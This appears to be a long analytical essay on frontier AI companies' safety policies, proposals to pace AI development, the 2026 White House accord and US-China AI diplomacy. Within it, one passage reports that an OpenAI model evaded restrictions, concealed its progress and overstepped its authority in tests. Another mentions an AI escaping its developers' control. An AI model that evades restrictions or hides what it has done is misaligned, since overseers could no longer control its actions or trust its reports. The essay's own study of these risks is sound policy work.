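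Anthropic has made some promises that hold whatever its rivals do. It will keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly because its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

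The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained a broader exception. The company wrote that some safeguards are much less useful to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what other companies did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions for using the exception.

### The defence of these exceptions, and how one can trigger another

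Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe. In that case, the company writes in its policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. This concern about relative position is instrumental, since Anthropic wants to stay near the front for what it could do there. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

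The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could force it to stop. There is a lot of room for disagreement about whether a model has reached such a level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

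The defence depends on two beliefs that a company has an interest in holding. The first is that its own models are safer than its rivals', though every developer may believe this. The second is that its rivals would not slow down if it did, but in Gan's model they do slow down to some extent.

Critics object that one company's exception can trigger another's. Suppose two companies each have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and each allows itself to drop to one point above the other. If both can see the other's safeguards accurately, neither has a reason to change. But if each underrates the other's by 2 points, company A thinks B is at 6 and drops to 7. Company B then thinks A is at 5 and drops to 6. After each adjusts once more, A is at 5 and B is at 4, although each has always believed it was the more careful of the two.

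OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risks have changed would stop this gradual weakening of safeguards only if OpenAI could find out what its rival was actually doing. Its promise not to increase overall risk would help only if it compared each change with the original level of risk, because each step looks small. Better information about rivals would therefore do more to prevent the weakening than stricter wording would.

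Williams and Freund also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's might use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. A real pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. Even so, Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's exception, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

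Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs within the next six months. But the three companies faced the same competition and could have reached the same conclusion separately.

### The July statement and Amodei's proposal

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, as well as senior staff at Google. Their personal comments suggest that many saw the problem the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the statement would create common knowledge, so that everyone would know the others also saw a possible need for coordination. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends on this kind of shared knowledge. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing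 ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

Signing was cheap, however, because the statement committed no company to anything.

Amodei went further in his September essay. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of lasting access that employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

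Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The slower pace depended on other companies and on government help, including exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei also wanted to keep American controls on chip exports. Like Anthropic's written policy, the essay contains an unconditional promise where the competitive disadvantage is small and a conditional one where it is large.

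Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe how Amodei ranked possible agreements with countries such as China from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of models before release
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves
- a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development

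Agreements are harder to reach when they restrict more of the competition, much as a complete nuclear test ban was harder to reach than a partial one. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared this to limits on nuclear missiles that let each country keep its deterrent.

Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to copy the embedded evaluators. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which removes one common excuse for delay. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already proposed an industry body to test the most advanced models. Meta was not among the companies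 Martin listed, although its chief scientist had signed the July statement.

Altman wrote that pacing meant progress would remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders would find such a promise hard to check, because they cannot see how fast a company could have gone.

OpenAI's promise to copy the evaluators fits what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this account is right, the wish not to fall behind can also make companies safer, because they compete for staff and reputation as well as for capability. This effect should be strongest for practices that are visible and require little sacrifice. A company that refuses to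 match a rival's slower pace might lose some recruits, but it could gain customers.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that the plan would let a few powerful companies in one country set the limits for everyone. He opposed the antitrust exemption for the same reason. Cohere is a smaller competitor and might lose from such rules, but that does not make the objection wrong.

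### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown. The companies agreed to four layers of controls for their most advanced models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

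Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the "constitution's" terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could sign without slowing down or caring whether its rivals kept their word. The signatures therefore show little about whether these companies would accept a slower pace.

The audits could still build trust, depending on who learns the results. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can learn something about the danger from such a review while competitors learn little about Anthropic's unreleased models. Redaction protects the company's lead but does not shorten the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg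 and Koh's model.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that oversight by the evaluators companies had promised remains voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies settle and publish the details.

### Whether any company has slowed

OpenAI held back a major model shortly before the accord. The Chinese journalist 梁 (2026) reports in *你放假，AI在进化* that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it missed two safety standards. The model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority or tell users clearly what it had done. In tests, it sometimes evaded restrictions and concealed its progress.

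OpenAI slowed only some of its work. It launched an AI agent that keeps working while its users are offline and released GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched Astra on important tasks at a fifth of the price. Some analysts considered the delay good business, since large customers could have brought claims after a harmful failure. A company with no interest in a shared slowdown might have made the same decision.

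Anthropic announced broader delays on 30 November. Some of them affect sales, while others affect how quickly the company can develop its next models.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
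| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January, but not in response to a particular incident, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Anthropic may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

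These are real sacrifices, and Anthropic did not make them conditional on a rival's delay. But Amodei has proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic's 14 days are about a sixth to a quarter of that. One would expect this difference from a company willing to slow down a little alone and much more if its rivals have to as well.

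Even with a delay, AI progress can be faster than it used to be. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If the pace doubles, a project that once took a year takes six months, or about seven and a half with a six-week delay.

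Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started the training run in November, since a shortage of chips or a technical problem can also delay a run. In August, Siegler (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026) noticed a lull in the race at the frontier, although no company had formally agreed to slow down. Outsiders could not tell from the lull alone whether companies were being careful, waiting for regulators or just between releases.

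OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry. The reports by Rojas, Johnson and InfoQ describe no comparable delay in training at OpenAI, Google, xAI or Meta. By early December, Anthropic had announced a limited slowdown of its own, but the companies had not agreed on a joint one.

### Whether calls for restraint protect a lead

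A less flattering explanation is that leading companies want a slower race because they are already ahead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists several ways they could benefit. A voluntary slowdown might prevent stricter laws, such as a proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. Companies could also use the time to earn back what they have spent, or blame safety for a plateau in their models' performance.

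The last suggestion fits poorly with Anthropic's filing. The company told potential investors that it expected progress to speed up, and securities law penalises misleading statements. Share prices are also some evidence against the cynical view. Martin points out that AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company could accept a temporary fall in return for rules that secured its position for years.

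The charge about smaller competitors is harder to dismiss. Amodei prefers pauses that last until a company has adequate safeguards, rather than a limit on computing power for research, because such pauses reward companies for making AI safer. They would also benefit companies that already spend heavily on safety, including Anthropic. But Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which counts slightly against the charge, though making such a recommendation takes little effort.

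The two explanations predict different behaviour when safety and rank conflict.

| Choice facing a leading company | If it mainly fears a shared disaster | If it mainly wants to protect its lead |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is about to overtake it during a safety delay | It may keep waiting | It ends the delay |
| A proposed rule slows only the most capable models, so others can catch up | It can support the rule | It opposes the rule |
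| Regulators offer to exempt small developers that pose little danger | It has no reason to object | It prefers expensive duties for everyone |
| Auditors would tell every company how advanced the others' unreleased models are | It can accept if its rivals do | It prefers secrecy |

Even these tests can fail if a company wants to keep its lead because it believes its own AI is safer than its rivals' and fears a disaster. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the Race to the Top works better for the company in front. Johnson took the November essay to suggest that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. A company with these views could end a delay when a rival caught up, and so could a company that only wanted market share.

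Outsiders cannot infer the relative-gains weight r from a delay either, unless they know what the company expected to gain from it. Suppose a delay lowers a company's payoff by 1, gives its rival an advantage worth 1, and reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 2 to each of them. The company's utility changes by 2 − 1 − r(2 + 1), or 1 − 3r, so it delays only if r is below 1/3. Now suppose the delay does not make the rival any safer but saves the company 2 in lawsuits and lost customers, with the other effects unchanged. The company's utility then changes by 2 − 1 − r, so it delays at any r below 1, but outsiders see the same delay as in the first case.

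Anthropic's decision in January could reveal more about its motives if a competitor releases a stronger model first. Waiting longer would then be hard to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. Starting on schedule would fit either that motive or a concern for safety, because the company might have finished the safety work it wanted to do.

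## What governments have done

Amodei's plan needed the US government's support and, eventually, an agreement with China. Both governments responded within two days of his September essay, and neither endorsed the plan.

### How Washington and Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown

On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted the need for some guardrails but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted safety measures but said that losing the American edge to China would threaten national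 security. White House adviser David Sacks told the executives they could slow down on their own.

Trump gave two separate reasons for refusing. A government that thinks the dangers won't materialise sees no benefit in slowing down, even if its relative-gains weight (r) is zero. A government that thinks the winner takes everything has a reason to race even if it doesn't value first place for its own sake. The reporter had also asked about the industry, not about a slowdown that included China, and a government that won't slow down alone might do so with its rival. In November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a broader refusal, although a president who rejects global rules might still accept a deal between two countries.

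China's official reply to Amodei's essay was milder than some reports suggested. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) attributes the accusation of a "Cold War playbook" to an editorial in the state-run Global Times. China's commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry was treating one executive's essay as if it were White House policy.

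In the essay, Amodei called for a slowdown. He also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

Xiang's objection is about relative gains, since a slower race would make China safer too. How much it should affect China's decision depends on what would happen if China refused. If Washington would keep its chip controls anyway, China would be behind in either a fast race or a slow one. The slow race is safer, and its main drawback for China is a lower chance of catching up. But if a slowdown gave the controls more time to work, joining would put China further behind, which would give it a better reason to refuse. The reports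 by ABC News and Stan don't include a Chinese response on whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes that affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before their new talks, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

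The delegations at the Geneva meeting had also been mismatched, according to Brookings, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Chinese officials seemed to see the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while American officials saw them as a way to manage particular risks.

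During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced more definite commitments. China's list of outcomes, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

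The White House published a fact sheet with the same two commitments on AI, which it calls "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither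 side has explained how the agreement on military decisions would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

| Subject | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September | Written statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written statements by both governments |
| Keeping AI under human control | September | Xi's remarks, in China's written account of the talks |
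| "Minimum guardrails" | November | Press reports of the talks, without details |
| Humans involved in military decisions | November | Bessent's description |

The third row comes from *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It also reports Xi saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". These remarks show what Beijing wanted to say publicly, but they are not terms that Washington accepted.

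Neither written commitment requires a country to give up any capability. Like the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a channel for incidents could reduce a shared danger without limiting the competition. Governments worried about relative gains would choose such measures, but so would governments that merely distrusted each other. A country loses little if its rival neglects a dialogue or ignores the channel.

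The military understanding could matter more. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). That is hard to accept if automated weapons react faster than people, because a force that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a person had approved a particular strike, so the understanding may be as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons.

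### What the chip controls reveal about American motives

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad. The Business Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

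A ban on sales is not enough to show why a government imposed it. Suppose a shipment of chips would be worth 1 unit to the United States and 3 to China. A U.S. government that subtracts r times China's gain from its own values the sale at 1 − 3r and refuses when r is above 1/3. A government with an r of zero also refuses if it expects China to use the chips to build weapons that would do the United States more than 1 unit of harm.

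The chip controls show that relative position matters to Washington, whatever the reason. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the United States explicitly designed its earlier chip controls to protect an American advantage in AI. The controls also cost American chipmakers sales, whereas the policies that held Japan back in the disputes of the 1980s mostly brought American companies business. The chip controls are therefore better evidence that Washington will accept economic losses to stay ahead, although they also help American AI developers against their Chinese competitors.

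The US government does not seem to object to every Chinese gain. At the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides also discussed tariff reductions of about $60 billion and agreed to maintain their trade truce. This is consistent with a government worrying mainly about gains China could turn into power, as Grieco and Powell would both expect. The evidence is weak, though, because even a government with a high r can accept a deal that benefits both sides equally.

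The chip controls most likely reflect both a fear of military use and a desire to stay ahead, and American officials probably want a lead because of what they fear China could do with one. A narrower policy would make the two motives easier to tell apart. A government that feared only military use could license chips for Chinese data centres open to inspection, while one that wanted to stay ahead in general would refuse those licences too.

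There is also a safety argument for the controls. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when rivals know each other's capabilities, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. Amodei's combination of chip controls and a slower pace follows this logic. But the argument works only if the leader uses the extra time for safety, and Trump's answer in September gave China little reason to expect that.

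### Whether AI favours the attacker

How much harm a leader in AI could do depends partly on whether AI makes attack easier than defence, and this may change as AI improves. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

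Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker must find at least one flaw the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 10% |

Attack is easiest when both sides search moderately well. If both search badly, the attacker seldom finds anything, and if both search very well, the defender has already repaired almost everything the attacker could find. AI that searches code cheaply improves both sides' searches, which could make the world more dangerous before it makes it safer. The example assumes that defenders repair flaws at once, but a hospital or power company may take months to install a repair, which would prolong the dangerous period.

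Recent tests suggest that attackers' abilities are rising fast. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April of that year.

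Nobody was actively defending the network in these tests, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show that attacking an undefended network has become cheap, but not that attackers now have the advantage, since a company could use the same models to find and repair its flaws first. A test with equally capable models on both sides would give better evidence of which side has the advantage.

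In the example, an early lead makes the leader much more dangerous to its rival, whereas a later lead mainly protects the leader. Suppose two rivals both find 10 percent of flaws, and one improves to 50 percent. The leader's chance of breaking into its rival's program rises from 61 percent to more than 99 percent, while the laggard's chance of breaking into the leader's falls to 40 percent. If both start at 90 percent and one improves to 99 percent, the leader's chance rises only from 61 to 65 percent, while the laggard's falls to 9 percent. If real cyber conflict works this way, concern over relative gains should be strongest during the transition and then ease.

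Biological weapons may not follow this pattern. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes them among technologies that appear much easier to weaponise than to defend against. But a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it, so terrorists may be more likely than great powers to use one. An advantage for attackers makes rivals less willing to cooperate when they fear each other, but gives them a reason to cooperate when both fear an attack by somebody else.

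### How far this is a contest between two states

By one measure, the United States has little competition in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese models are also closer to American ones than the gap in computing power suggests. ABC News describes them as often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable.

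Washington could slow American AI companies at little risk if computing power decides the race, because those companies would then mainly be racing one another. But if Chinese developers can keep up with far fewer chips, the United States could lose its lead by slowing down. Even then, the risk depends largely on how long the slowdown lasts. If China would need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a six-week halt would use up about a ninth of the lead, and slowing down for six weeks without halting would use up less.

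No third state is close to either country in developing the most advanced models, so Snidal's result that cooperation gets easier with more states is of little help here. Other states matter more as suppliers and hosts. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, a Dutch company builds the machines those factories depend on, and several countries host the data centres that the new American rule is meant to cover. A limit on computing power would be hard to enforce without these states. Each government also has to manage several competing companies at home, and its ability to keep a promise to a rival government depends on how well it controls them.

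### What each side fears from the other's lead

Each side describes the other's lead mainly as a threat to its own power and safety. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and Johnson spoke of national security. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking hegemony. Earlier, when American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, the ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

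Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it. That fear does not require different values, since two democracies could have it if either could cut off the other's supply of chips or AI models. Amodei's argument does involve values, because he calls China autocratic and considers its victory worse for that reason.

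These statements suggest that enmity (e) is high, but not how high. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that the loser gets very little, which would put e near 1. But leaders say such things partly to persuade voters, and the same two governments were extending a trade truce. If fear of coercion explains most of the enmity, guarantees of access to chips and models could reduce it without either country changing its political system.

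### Safety research that rivals could share

Some safety research helps both sides without helping either catch up or pull ahead. Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas like this by asking what could go wrong if rivals worked together. They identify four risks:

- The research could advance the most powerful AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival more than oneself.
- It could reveal sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
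- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Only the second risk is strictly about relative gains. A country could worry about the first even if both sides gained equally, because more capable AI may be more dangerous for everyone.

Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in four areas. They judge cooperation to be less difficult on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

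| Area | Why cooperation could be fairly safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used) | It mostly confirms what a developer already knows | Inspectors could learn about chips and security; a rival could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols (shared standards and best practices) | They mostly write down what both sides already know | A country could shape the standards to suit its own companies |
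| Infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) | Each side can see how the other uses a shared system | A rival could use it to build more capable AI or tamper with it |
| Evaluations (tests of what AI can do) | Tests for false or biased output reveal little that is sensitive | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities could help a rival improve its own |

Verification can reveal secrets, but negotiators can limit what it reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing AI verification tools in the open and paying people who find hidden flaws in them. The United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests during the Cold War.

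The researchers ranked the areas by their own judgement of risk. They did not measure the risks or study the benefits of each area, so the safest areas to share may not be the most useful. Neither verification nor protocols would by themselves make a powerful model follow its developers' intentions.

Researchers already work together more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017. Most American safety research still has no foreign co-author. Collaboration can also advance capabilities, as it did in 2015, when a team at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing introduced a method that greatly improved deep learning.

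### Whether limited cooperation can work

Both Brookings and Bucknall et al. see room for limited cooperation, and the incident channel is a natural place to start. The two governments could first agree on what counts as an AI incident and what information a warning should contain. That would fill the gap Berkowitz identified without requiring either side to reveal how its models work. The channel could be valuable in a crisis, since an AI system that escaped its developers' control and broke into foreign networks might look like a deliberate government attack.

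*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a more ambitious measure, an "off switch" that would give countries the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development together if they decide to. Governments could build much of it without agreeing that a halt is necessary, so they would commit to less at the start than they would with a slowdown. But they would have to monitor advanced chips, and a country might refuse to help build the switch if it expected its rival to use it only when the rival was losing.

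Sceptics doubt that cooperation can achieve much while the competition continues. Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power needed for advanced AI. Garekar considers significant global cooperation unlikely before a major incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). The history of the Geneva channel supports their doubts, since a dialogue that one change of government can end is a weak basis for a long agreement.

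Distrust weakens some measures more than others. It is a strong objection to a joint slowdown or to the understanding on military AI, because a side that kept its promise could suffer if the other secretly broke it. It is a much weaker objection to the incident channel, which is useful because the two governments might otherwise assume the worst about each other. But a government that reported a serious failure at one of its leading companies would reveal something about that company's most advanced work, so the first such warning would be better evidence of willingness to cooperate than the agreement to set up the channel.
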